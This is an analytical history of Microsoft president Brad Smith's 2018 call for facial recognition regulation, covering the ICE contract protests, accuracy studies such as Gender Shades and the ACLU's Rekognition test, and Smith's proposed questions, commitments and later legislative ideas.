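# Brad Smith's July 2018 call for facial recognition regulation

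## The ICE contract and the dispute over facial recognition before July 2018

On 13 July 2018 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, published a blog post titled "Facial recognition technology: The need for public regulation and corporate responsibility". He asked the US Congress to regulate facial recognition software, which compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm a claimed identity or find out who someone is. Microsoft sold such software. Technology companies rarely ask for rules on their own inventions, and Microsoft was the first of the technology giants to ask for regulation of facial recognition, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft Urges Congress to Regulate Use of Facial Recognition*.

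Smith's post followed a June protest by Microsoft employees over the company's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Department of Homeland Security agency that enforces immigration law. It also followed a campaign by civil liberties groups against Amazon, which was selling a competing facial recognition product to police.

### How the software works and what Microsoft sold

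Face API, the facial recognition service that Microsoft sold to other organisations through its cloud, extracts features from each photograph and turns them into a numerical record called a template. When a customer submits a new picture, the software makes a template from it and calculates a match score for how similar the two templates are. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* (2019), a guide for customers, describes a score from 0 to 1. The customer sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. A later edition of the note warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

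When a bank customer claims to be a certain account holder, facial recognition software can check the claim by comparing the customer's face with the template on file for that account. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software compares an unknown face with every template in a database. It then returns a ranked list of candidates, or an empty list if no similarity score reaches the threshold.

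In both uses, the software can match the wrong person or miss the right one. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. For bank logins, Microsoft advised customers to minimize false matches and offer another way in for people the software wrongly rejects. Searches are harder because each one compares a face with many others. If the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, a single bank login carries very little risk, but a search of a million stored faces will return about ten wrong candidates on average.

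In 2018, Microsoft's website advertised that customers could "search, identify, and match faces" in a private repository of up to a million people, according to Gulf News. Microsoft also offered to detect hair colour and emotions such as anger or disgust. Its showcase customer was Uber, whose app periodically asked drivers for a selfie before they could accept rides. Microsoft's Face API compared the selfie with the driver's photograph on file, and Uber could suspend the account if the two did not match. In Microsoft's *How Uber is using driver selfies to enhance security* (2016), an Uber manager recalled that the service had originally supported 1,000 users and that Uber had asked for a million.

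Uber's check was a one-to-one comparison, and the drivers knew about it. Civil liberties groups worried mainly about searches, because police could use them to identify people in photographs or video without their knowledge, including at a political protest. It was unclear whether Microsoft had customers who ran such searches. In July 2018 a company spokeswoman declined to say whether Microsoft provided facial recognition to government agencies other than ICE, or whether it placed any specific restrictions on customers.

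### The evidence on accuracy

The accuracy figures then in the news came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies whose software they tested. They had noticed that the photograph collections researchers used to measure face software consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of one US government collection and 86.2% of another widely available one. A product could therefore score well on such a collection and still fail often on darker faces.

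Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and recorded how often each got a person's sex wrong.

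Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of all faces. Its error rate was 0% for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women, 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Its rivals did worse on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could in principle explain the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of comparable resolution and included many people of both skin groups. Among these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

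These numbers measure how accurately the software classified people's sex, not how often it confused one person with another. They do not show that Microsoft's product misidentified one darker-skinned woman in five. Face API predicted sex with a separate function, which verification and identification did not use. Buolamwini and Gebru left it to later research to test whether those functions had the same gaps. They had reason to suspect so, because a 2012 study they cited had found the facial recognition systems used by US police less accurate on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

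On 26 June 2018 Microsoft announced an improved classifier, claiming to have cut error rates by up to 20 times for men and women with darker skin and by nine times for all women. It had expanded its training and test data, collected new images with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and revised the classifier. Microsoft published no new error rates. A twentyfold cut from 20.8% would leave about 1%, but "up to" leaves it unclear which group had the full reduction.

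Raji and Buolamwini (2019) provided outside confirmation in *Actionable Auditing*, retesting the three companies on the same portraits in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, which puts Microsoft's rate at roughly 3% or lower. Amazon, which the first study had left out, had an error rate of 31.37% for the same group. Microsoft has since withdrawn sex classification from general sale.

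### The January 2018 post and the June protest

The dispute over Microsoft's work with ICE began with a marketing post on the company's blog. On 24 January 2018, in *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government*, Microsoft executive Tom Keane announced that ICE had granted an "authority to operate" to Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud computing service for US public agencies. This formal security approval meant that ICE could keep its most sensitive unclassified data on Microsoft's machines. Keane wrote that cloud services "can help employees make more informed decisions faster", since Azure Government would let them process data on devices in the field or "utilize deep learning capabilities to accelerate facial recognition and identification".

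That sentence describes a possibility. Keane named no ICE project that used facial recognition and did not claim that ICE had bought the technology. But he then wrote that ICE was "currently implementing transformative technologies" and that Microsoft was "proud to support this work". Readers could easily conclude that facial recognition was part of that work, and in June many did.

By then the Trump administration had adopted a "zero tolerance" policy of referring for prosecution everyone it caught crossing the border without authorisation. As a result, officials had separated about 2,000 children from their parents, Frenkel (2018) reported in *Microsoft Employees Protest Work With ICE, as Tech Industry Mobilizes Over Immigration*. On Monday 18 June, social media users found and shared Keane's post. Many Microsoft employees had not known that the company worked with ICE, and two told Gizmodo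 that they were considering leaving (*Microsoft Employees Up in Arms Over Cloud Contract With ICE*).

Someone at Microsoft then removed the passage on ICE between 9:50 and 10:00 that morning, Pacific time, according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Removed And Then Replaced A Reference To Working With ICE*. The company put it back after reporters asked about it. A spokesman called the edit a mistake and said an employee had made it after seeing comments on social media (Bergen and Bass, 2018, *Microsoft Removes Mention of ICE Cloud Work After Protests*).

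Microsoft initially told BuzzFeed News that facial recognition was available to ICE through Azure, but that it did not believe ICE was buying or using it for anything to do with separating families. This denial left open other uses. Engadget's *Microsoft takes flak for working with ICE* (2018) gave a broader account, in which Microsoft doubted that ICE used facial recognition at all. The company said publicly that it was "dismayed" by the separations. It later added that it was not aware of anyone using Azure to separate families, in a revised statement that GeekWire (2018) printed in full.

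About a dozen employees thought this did not go far enough and drafted an open letter to Satya Nadella, the chief executive. They posted it on an internal message board on the afternoon of Tuesday 19 June, and more than 100 colleagues signed within hours. The full text appears in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. The signers made three demands:

1. Microsoft should cancel its Azure Government contract with ICE immediately.
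2. It should publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would work with clients who violate international human rights law.
3. It should commit to transparency and review of its contracts with government agencies, in the United States and elsewhere.

They quoted Keane's words about facial recognition back to the company and described the technology as "powerful capabilities" in the hands of an agency that had shown itself willing to carry out cruel policies. They put the value of the contract at $19.4 million. Bergen and Bass, using Bloomberg's government contracting data, gave $19.14 million in active contracts. The difference may come from a dropped digit. Neither figure shows how much of the money, if any, paid for artificial intelligence.

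That evening Jason Zander, the vice-president in charge of Azure, answered employees on an internal forum. Zander wrote that Microsoft was moving ICE's older mail, calendar, messaging and document management systems to the cloud, and was "not doing anything with AI, Cognitive Services, or facial recognition". (Cognitive Services was the product family that included Face API.) This denial was much wider than Monday's. Gizmodo saw an inconsistency with the January post and asked Microsoft to explain it. The two accounts can both be true, because Keane had described what Azure could do for ICE, while Zander described what ICE was using it for. But outsiders had only Microsoft's word for how ICE was using Azure, and Zander was describing the "current engagement", which did not rule out later purchases. Smith repeated the denial in the July post.

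Nadella wrote to all staff the same evening. In the memo, *My views on U.S. immigration policy* (Nadella, 2018), he called the separation of families "abhorrent" and "cruel and abusive", and listed the same four office functions as Zander had. He assured employees that Microsoft was not working with the government on any project related to separating children from parents. He did not mention facial recognition and, as GeekWire noted, did not directly address the employees' letter. The contract stayed in place. Signers found the reply "inadequate", according to a source cited in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018).

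Mat Marquis, an independent developer, ended a contract with Microsoft and promised to give the last payment to a group that helped separated families. The artist Jer Thorp pulled out of a talk at a Microsoft event and asked the company to state plainly whether it had let ICE use its facial recognition tools and whether it had built custom AI for the agency.

### Amazon, Google and Salesforce

On 22 May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published public records showing that police were using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for facial recognition. The sheriff of Washington County, Oregon, and the city of Orlando, Florida, had become customers in 2017. The county had built a database of at least 300,000 mugshots and an app that let deputies check a photograph against it. In Orlando, according to Amazon, the software was searching live footage from cameras around the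 city for "people of interest". *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), the ACLU's investigation, also described Amazon's offer of free consulting to Orlando and a secrecy agreement with Washington County. The ACLU asked both governments for records of any prior public discussion or any rules on use, and neither identified any.

The same day, the ACLU and some 40 other groups and affiliates wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking that Amazon take Rekognition "off the table for governments" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). They warned that federal agencies could use it to track immigrants continuously and that local police could use it to pick out protesters from body camera footage. The records proved the sales and the deployment, but the abuses were predictions, and the coalition did not point to any that had already happened.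 It argued that Amazon placed no meaningful limits on what governments did with the product, so only the police's own restraint would prevent abuse.

The campaign reached Amazon's headquarters on 18 June, the day Keane's post resurfaced. The ACLU's Washington affiliate brought more than 150,000 petition signatures, a letter from nearly 70 organisations and another from Amazon shareholders, according to the press release accompanying the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). Three days later, more than 100 Amazon employees sent Bezos their own letter, which Business Insider obtained. They asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, to disclose which police agencies used its services and how, and to stop hosting Palantir, a data analysis company whose software ICE relied on for detentions and deportations.

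Employees had some reason to think such letters worked. At Google, more than 4,000 people had signed one against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and at least a dozen had resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). But Google signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Hundreds of employees objected again, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged their leverage to be limited.

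Salesforce, which sells business software, gave its staff about the same answer as Microsoft had. More than 650 employees asked it to reconsider a contract with Customs and Border Protection, the agency that polices the border. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, called the family separations immoral but kept the contract, saying the agency's border policy did not involve the company's software. Salesforce also pledged $1 million to help the families (Bloomberg, *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities*, 2018).

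The Microsoft employees asked for less than Amazon's employees did on facial recognition. They wanted Microsoft to drop ICE as a customer, and they cited facial recognition as an example of what ICE might do with Azure. Their demands would not have stopped Microsoft from selling Face API to an American police department unless someone first established that the department violated international human rights law.

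## What the post argued and what it promised

In the post of 13 July, Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology*, Smith started from the idea that any tool, even a broom, can do good or harm, and that a more powerful tool can do more of both. Some of his examples were already common, such as sorting photographs and unlocking an iPhone or a Windows laptop. He also asked readers to imagine cameras that spotted a missing child in the street or helped police pick out a terrorist on his way into an arena, and a phone app that identified people for a blind user as they came into the room. He contrasted these with a government that tracked everywhere you had walked over the past month, a database of everyone who had attended a political rally, and shops in a mall that shared information about which shelves you had browsed and what you had bought.

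Smith did not mention how similar some of these cases are. To find the missing child, a camera network has to check the faces of everyone who passes, and the same network could record who went to the rally. The two uses differ in what the operator searches for and keeps, and better software will not resolve that difference.

Smith conceded that the software worked better for white men than for white women and was more accurate in "identifying" people with lighter skin. He did not mention that researchers had found such a gap in Microsoft's own product. If he had the *Gender Shades* figures in mind, "identifying" was also the wrong word, since Buolamwini and Gebru had tested how well the products classified faces as male or female. Microsoft's follow-up post of December 2018, *Facial recognition*, described such research correctly. But Smith's larger point in July was that the technology would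 still threaten basic freedoms even if the industry removed the bias.

### Smith's account of the ICE contract

Smith then traced the June protests to a tweet that "quickly blew up on social media". He repeated what Nadella and Zander had told employees, that the contract supported ICE's email, calendar, messaging and document management, and that Microsoft had no part in separating families. He described the work as the kind that goes on in every government agency and virtually every business. He added that the company had since confirmed that the contract "isn't being used for facial recognition at all", though outsiders still had only Microsoft's word for these claims.

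Smith wrote that "some" had suggested Microsoft cancel the contract. He did not say that they included more than 100 Microsoft employees, although he mentioned protests by staff at Amazon and Salesforce. He gave Microsoft's employees more credit at a Washington event that December, saying "These are issues our employees have raised", according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *Facial Recognition* (2018).

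Near the end of the post, Smith responds to the demand that Microsoft cancel its ICE contract, without naming ICE. He wrote that an agency that does something objectionable today "may do something that is laudable tomorrow", so the country needs principles in law that outlast a single administration. That is a good reason to have general rules but a weaker one to keep serving a particular agency, because a company that withdraws can return when the agency changes its conduct.

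### The case for regulation

Smith gave several arguments for a law, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

Smith began by arguing that a government has to control its own use of technology, and he called this "the only effective way" to do it. He meant that Congress should oversee what executive agencies did with facial recognition, not that the police should watch themselves. A legislature can require a warrant or punish misuse, while a supplier can write conditions into a contract but will often have no way of seeing whether a detective keeps to them. Still, "only" is too strong, because a supplier can refuse to sell, which at least keeps its own product from the police.

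Smith thought such a refusal would achieve little because of competition. Even if some companies change their practices, "problems will remain if others do not". Suppose a police department has $1 million to spend on software for identifying people at protests, and two companies sell equally good products. If the first declines on principle, the department buys from the second. The protesters are no better off, and the first company has lost a $1 million sale to its rival. The department goes without the software only if both companies decline, and each has reason to fear that the other will not. A law against this use removes that fear. The law would work best if it bound the police as well as these two sellers, since a third company, perhaps a foreign one, could otherwise sell to them.

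The example supports Smith's conclusion that stopping the use requires a common rule, but it does not show that the first company may as well sell. The company may not want to take part in something it thinks wrong, even if others do, and it has its staff and reputation to consider. Its refusal may also do some good. The example assumed two equally good products, but if the second costs more or works less well, the department may buy later or not at all. The department may also buy the worse product and stop more of the wrong people, so a difference in quality does not always favour refusing. Smith cannot have thought refusals pointless, because he reported in the same post that Microsoft had made some.

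Smith acknowledged that competition also crosses borders, and he expected that national regulators would need to coordinate. But Lashinsky (2018) observed that Smith never mentioned China, where many of his worst fears were already coming true.

Smith also doubted that companies should restrain the police on their own, even if they could. He thought it "more sensible" for an elected government to regulate companies than the other way round. In *Tools and Weapons*, the 2019 book he wrote with his colleague Carol Ann Browne, he said more bluntly that "no one elected us". In *Tool Without A Handle*, Cosson (2019), a former Microsoft employee, found the same view in the company's 2006 testimony to Congress about how American internet firms should respond to Chinese censorship.

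The employees who wanted Microsoft to drop ICE as a customer could reply that they were not asking the company to regulate anyone. A shop that turns a customer away does not govern that customer. Smith's own point about rivals supports this reply, because one company's refusal does not bind the police if they can buy from another. Smith's argument is stronger where a few suppliers control the whole market, or where a company tries to dictate how the police do their work.

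Finally, Smith argued that rules can be good for an industry. Carmakers resisted regulation for decades, yet people now broadly accept the laws behind seat belts, air bags and better fuel economy, and he thought the same was true of air safety, food and medicines. Consumers trust a product more when every seller has to follow clear rules. This argument fits a bank that wants its customers to log in with their faces, but it fits the police less well. A driver buys the car and wears the seat belt, but when a police department buys facial recognition, the risk of wrongful arrest falls on other people.

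Smith told an audience at the Brookings Institution that Microsoft favoured regulation "not because we're behind, but because we are ahead", and cited a government test in which its algorithms had come at or very near the top. This answers the charge that Microsoft wanted help in catching up, but it could still have had a commercial motive, since the company with the most accurate product has the least to fear from an accuracy requirement.

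### Eight questions and a commission

Smith did not say what the law should contain. He gave lawmakers a list of eight questions, which he called a starting point.

Three of the post's questions concern the police and the security services. Should people oversee police use of facial recognition, and should the law restrict the use of an unaided match as evidence of guilt or innocence? Should civilians oversee agencies' use of the technology for national security? What legal measures could prevent racial profiling and other rights violations while still permitting beneficial uses?

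Smith asked whether public authorities and others should have to meet a minimum level of accuracy. He did not discuss how to set that minimum, which is difficult because a product can perform well overall and still fail one group badly, as *Gender Shades* had shown.

In two questions about notice and consent, Smith asked whether retailers should have to post a visible notice when they use facial recognition in public spaces, and whether companies should have to obtain people's consent before collecting their images for it. If consent were required, he also asked in what situations and how companies should obtain it. In the remaining two questions, he asked whether people should have the right to know which stored photographs have been linked to their names and faces, and whether those who believe a system has misidentified them should have legal rights.

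Smith did not answer the seven "should" questions among the eight, though a reader could easily assume he meant yes. Only his question about racial profiling takes a side, since it asks how to prevent profiling, not whether to. Gulf News reported that a spokeswoman declined to discuss the company's position on consent. Some of the questions already had answers elsewhere. European Union law generally required consent before a company collected the biometric data that facial recognition depends on, and Illinois had similar restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had recommended in 2012 that certain companies give people an easy way to opt out, but Congress never wrote that into law. Smith also left out some questions that civil liberties groups would have put near the top, such as whether the police should have the technology at all.

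Smith asked Congress to create a bipartisan expert commission to work out the answers before Congress legislated. The commission would recommend new laws and better ways for Congress to oversee the technology across the executive branch. As precedents, Smith cited the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 28 such bodies he said Congress had created in the previous decade, on subjects ranging from protecting children in disasters to the future of the army.

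The figure of 28 commissions matches the count for 2007 to 2016 in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017), which Smith quoted. But six of the 28 were set up to organise commemorations, such as the centenary of John F. Kennedy's birth. The 9/11 Commission is not a close parallel either, because Congress set it up to investigate a past event. Smith was proposing the more common kind of commission, which studies a policy problem and reports back.

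Such a commission cannot change the law, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations. The Congressional Research Service lists three advantages of commissions: their expertise, the time they can give to a complicated subject, and the better chance that both parties will accept their advice. Critics say that legislators use them to avoid blame for difficult decisions. Commissions also take time. For those created between 1989 and 2016, Congress set reporting deadlines ranging from 120 days to four and a half years, with over three-quarters at two years or less. Even if Congress had created one promptly in 2018, its report might not have arrived until 2020. Congress would still have had to vote on a law, and nothing would have stopped police from buying the software in the meantime. Smith soon became impatient, and in December Microsoft wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019.

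### The four commitments

Smith accepted that companies had duties of their own while they waited for Congress. He made four commitments for Microsoft:

1. It would keep working to reduce bias in its facial recognition software.
2. It would draw up principles for its facial recognition work and publish them.
3. It would go more slowly in deploying the technology.
4. It would take a full part in public debate about policy.

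On bias, Smith promised continued work with academics and other companies, data sets that better reflected the world's diversity, and a more diverse workforce. He said the subject was a priority for Microsoft's internal Aether Committee, which advises on AI ethics, but he gave no target for error rates and no date. He did set a rough deadline for the principles. Microsoft would spend "up to a few months" consulting employees, customers, academics, and human rights and privacy groups, and would build on the United Nations' guiding principles for business and human rights. The deadline made this second promise the easiest for outsiders to check, and the company published its principles that December. The fourth promise required little of Microsoft, since a company would normally want a say in how the government regulates its products. But Smith did promise to share information about the technology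 with officials, civil liberties organisations and the public.

The commitment to go slowly affected sales most directly. Playing on the Silicon Valley motto "Move fast and break things", Smith warned that companies that moved too fast with facial recognition might break people's fundamental rights. Partly on the Aether Committee's advice, Microsoft was "moving more deliberately" with its facial recognition consulting and contracting work, and it had turned down some customers' requests where it saw greater risks to human rights. Smith did not identify the customers or describe what they had wanted, and the company declined to give Bloomberg News details (*Microsoft calls for AI face recognition software regulation*, 2018). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Microsoft had refused a police force or a shopping centre, or how much business it had given up. For customers who bought the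 technology without consulting or contracting help, Smith promised that Microsoft would monitor potential uses and provide more information about the software's limits, but he announced no new restriction.

Smith admitted that the principles would be harder to apply to some services than to others. He wrote that a company can readily manage a complete service or its own consultants' work, but that it is harder to regulate what third parties do with infrastructure and "off-the-shelf capabilities", a phrase he did not define. A city that uses Face API, for example, sends its photographs to software that Microsoft wrote and runs, so Microsoft can set conditions and cut the city off if it breaks them. If the city hires Microsoft's consultants to build a system, Microsoft knows still more about the project. But if the city rents ordinary computing power and storage on Azure and installs another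 firm's facial recognition program, Microsoft might not know what the program does. Smith proposed no solution and wrote only that these distinctions "will need consideration".

ICE was a customer for this kind of infrastructure. Smith's denial covered any facial recognition software used under the contract, whoever had written it, but only as of July 2018. Principles that applied only to Microsoft's own facial recognition products would not prevent ICE from later running someone else's on Azure.

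### How unusual the request was

Microsoft was the first big technology company to "raise serious alarms" about facial recognition, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft raises alarms about face recognition* (2018). Others had already voiced concerns, and Gulf News described Microsoft as joining "a growing call" for limits. Bloomberg News called Smith's request for regulation only "somewhat unusual", and noted that he and Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had argued earlier in the year that advances in AI would require new laws. Amazon had struck a different tone in June, when its AI general manager, Matt Wood, called it "the wrong approach to impose a ban on promising new technologies". Smith had not asked for a ban, however, so the two companies' positions were closer than Wood's statement suggests.

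Smith cited two precedents. One was from November 2005, when, as Microsoft's general counsel, he told members of Congress that "the time has come" for a national privacy standard. Microsoft (2005) set out four principles for such a law: a single federal standard that would override state laws, more openness about how organisations use personal information, more control for individuals, and a minimum level of security. Microsoft (2005) also published an interview in which Smith complained that more than 20 states had passed separate financial privacy laws since 2004. The security expert Schneier (2005) called the announcement "good news" in *Microsoft Calls for National Privacy Law*. Microsoft (2011) later went further and endorsed a particular privacy bill, named after Senators John Kerry and John McCain.

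The other precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law that took effect in May 2018. Microsoft (2018) wrote that it had supported the regulation enthusiastically since 2012. It extended the law's main rights, such as the right to see and delete one's data, to its consumer customers worldwide. In the same announcement, it told businesses that most would comply more cheaply by keeping their data in Microsoft's cloud.

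The request was therefore unusual for the industry and new for this product, but Microsoft had been asking for privacy laws for 13 years and had commercial reasons for wanting them. It was also less definite than the earlier requests, because Smith asked questions where in 2005 he had told Congress what the law should say. Gulf News suggested that Microsoft might be trying to get ahead of strict new state laws on facial recognition. This is plausible because the 2005 campaign openly sought to override state laws, but the post gives it little support. Smith called facial recognition "a national issue" but did not ask Congress to override the states. He had reason to know how slow Congress could be, because it had still not passed the general privacy law he had requested in 2005.

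Smith did not offer to stop selling facial recognition to the police or anyone else while Congress deliberated, and he attached no draft law. The ICE contract continued, so Microsoft did not meet the employees' first demand. They had also asked for a policy against working with clients that violated international human rights law. Smith promised principles that would draw on human rights standards, but they would cover only facial recognition. He promised nothing in response to the employees' request for transparency and review of Microsoft's government contracts.

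## Responses from critics and rivals, and Microsoft's detailed proposals, July 2018 to January 2019

Neema Singh Guliani, legislative counsel at the ACLU, objected the same day to Smith's decision to keep selling facial recognition while Congress deliberated. Guliani called Microsoft "absolutely right" that the country needed to debate police use of the technology, but wanted Congress to impose an immediate moratorium on its use until lawmakers had decided whether to allow it, since no law had ever explicitly authorised it. Guliani also asked Microsoft, Amazon and others to stop selling it to governments.

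Smith and Guliani disagreed about what police should be allowed to do while the debate lasted. Under Smith's plan, police could keep buying and using the software while a commission worked and Congress voted, and indefinitely if Congress never acted. A moratorium would make police wait, which would give people who wanted the technology a reason to press Congress to act. But police would also lose uses Smith valued, such as finding a missing child, unless Congress made exceptions.

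The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not want police to use facial recognition at all. Its lawyer Adam Schwartz told VentureBeat that, without a ban, the group would want police to have a warrant based on probable cause of a serious crime and to use equipment with a certified error rate below 5%. The error rate condition needs more detail, because if 5% meant false matches between pairs of strangers, a search of a million faces would return 50,000 wrong candidates. Chris Calabrese of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, told Government Technology that police should be able to use the software to investigate crimes if they had a warrant, but not to scan crowds.

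Rick Myers, who ran an association of big-city police chiefs, complained in the same article that limits on police cameras caused far more fuss than businesses' use of similar technology. He added that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in public places. The Supreme Court had weakened that argument in June, when it ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that people have such an expectation in the record of their physical movements. The complaint about businesses is a reason to regulate them too, which Smith was proposing.

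Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law asked how Microsoft would answer its own eight questions, and what it would say when legislators drafted bills. A company can support regulation in general and still lobby against every specific bill. Microsoft had done little to settle this doubt. Its spokeswoman would not give Gulf News a position even on consent, which European and Illinois law already regulated. Illinois also let people sue for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to *Industry Player Calls for Biometrics Regulation; Will Policymakers Jump?*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website.

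Michael Posner, a professor at New York University's business school, was more welcoming. In *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology*, he praised Smith's leadership on human rights and called an expert commission "critically important", though no panacea. But he warned that governments too often misuse such technology, and he wanted companies to develop industry standards based on human rights. Standards might arrive sooner than a law and could cover sales to governments that will never pass one. However, they bind only the companies that adopt them, which was Smith's own worry about rivals. The United States had already tried something similar when a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, held meetings to write voluntary best practices for facial recognition. Consumer and privacy groups walked out and said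 the result offered "no real protection for individuals".

### Amazon's position and the ACLU's test

Google, Facebook and IBM appear not to have replied to Smith directly, and according to the Wiley note, other major technology companies had not publicly embraced his call. But Brian Brackeen, chief executive of Kairos, a competing facial recognition company, argued that week for binding accuracy standards so that government tools would work equally well across American society.

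Amazon had set out its view in June, after the ACLU's campaign against Rekognition began. In *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*, Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, wrote that nobody had reported any police abuse of the product. Amazon's terms forbade illegal or harmful uses, and customers who broke them lost access. Wood compared a ban to stopping people from buying computers because someone might do harm with one.

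The comparison fits a ban on the technology better than it fits the ACLU's demand that Amazon stop selling it to governments. The lack of reported abuse was also weak evidence. People whom police wrongly stopped might never learn that software had picked them out, and neither Washington County nor Orlando had been able to show the ACLU any rules for judging whether an officer had misused it.

Two weeks after Smith's post, the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition on members of Congress. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for the face of every member of the House and Senate. The test used Amazon's default settings and cost $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis and five other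 members of the Congressional Black Caucus, with people who had been arrested.

That is about 5% of the 535 members. Rekognition made only about one error in every 480,000 comparisons, but each search involved 25,000 of them. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. So roughly one in ten members of colour got a false match, against one in 25 of the others. The software may not explain all of this difference. Snow did not give the racial make-up of the arrest photographs, and if they showed a disproportionate number of people of colour, Rekognition had more chances to confuse those members with someone else. But a police database can have the same imbalance, in which case innocent people of colour would still face more false matches.

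Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the match threshold too low by leaving it at the default of 80%. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs or chairs, but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, then gave 99% as the threshold for police. He reported that Amazon had rerun the test at that threshold, against a collection of faces 30 times larger, and found no false matches.

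This is a fair reply to anyone who took 28 as the number of errors police would get at the strictest setting. But it leaves out how many genuine matches they would miss, and a detective whose searches return nothing has a reason to lower the threshold. The ACLU's choice of threshold was also not unusual. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cited instructions, published jointly by Amazon and Washington County in 2017, for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%.

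The county's actual practice was even looser. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a news report from early 2019 that the county's system returned the five closest faces however low their scores. An Amazon spokesman defended this at the time and spoke positively of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon later went back to recommending a 99% confidence level, but police could still choose their own.

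### What Smith proposed in December

On 6 December 2018 Smith spoke at the Brookings Institution and published a second post. He had dropped the idea of waiting for a commission. In the post he wrote that there were now "sufficient answers for good, initial legislation", and that in five years the technology might have spread too far to control easily. At Brookings he said he wanted Congress to include a chapter on facial recognition in a new privacy law, but expected a state or even a city to act first. He also said Microsoft was already helping legislators with drafts, which partly answered Bedoya.

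Smith wanted to inform buyers about accuracy before setting any minimum standard for it. Companies would have to explain in plain terms what their software could and could not do, and let independent groups test it and publish the results. Online services would have to provide a technical connection for testing. Smith complained that some companies had almost immediately dismissed advocacy groups' tests as deficient. He did not name Amazon, but the description fits its response in July. He thought a testing law in one important state might be enough, because a company that opened its product to testers there would in effect open it everywhere.

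Darrell West of Brookings asked whether the law should require a minimum level of accuracy. Smith preferred to wait a couple of years to see whether better information and competition could solve the problem, and to consider further protections if they didn't. Competition is less likely to help when the police are the buyers, because their errors harm other people. Washington County had the information about thresholds and still preferred to get more leads.

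Smith also wanted trained people to review a match before an organisation made a decision that could cause someone harm or affect their rights, freedom or privacy. He called the people affected "consumers", so it is unclear whether the rule would cover an officer deciding whom to arrest. Review is also an imperfect check, because the software is designed to find faces that look alike, and a reviewer who sees two similar faces and a high score may simply agree.

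Smith proposed one specific limit on the police, who would need a court order to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public, except in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury. Judges would usually require probable cause, as they do for a search warrant, though Smith was open to narrow exceptions such as finding missing people. He drew on *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone records that show where someone has been, and argued that our faces deserve the same protection as our phones.

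This rule would stop a detective from following someone from camera to camera for a month on a hunch. It would not cover a deputy who runs one photograph through a mugshot database, because that is not ongoing surveillance. On Smith's wording, it also would not cover a department that films a political rally and later identifies everyone in the footage, although he had warned in July about a database of everyone at a rally. In MuckRock's *ACLU leads coalition urging limits on use of facial recognition*, Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington called the technology "game changing" because police can apply it to any existing video. They therefore do not have to decide in advance whom to follow.

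### A shopper with nowhere else to go

Smith proposed that organisations using facial recognition to identify consumers be required to post a conspicuous notice. The law would then treat anyone who entered the shop, or kept using the website, as having consented. People who objected could "vote with their feet".

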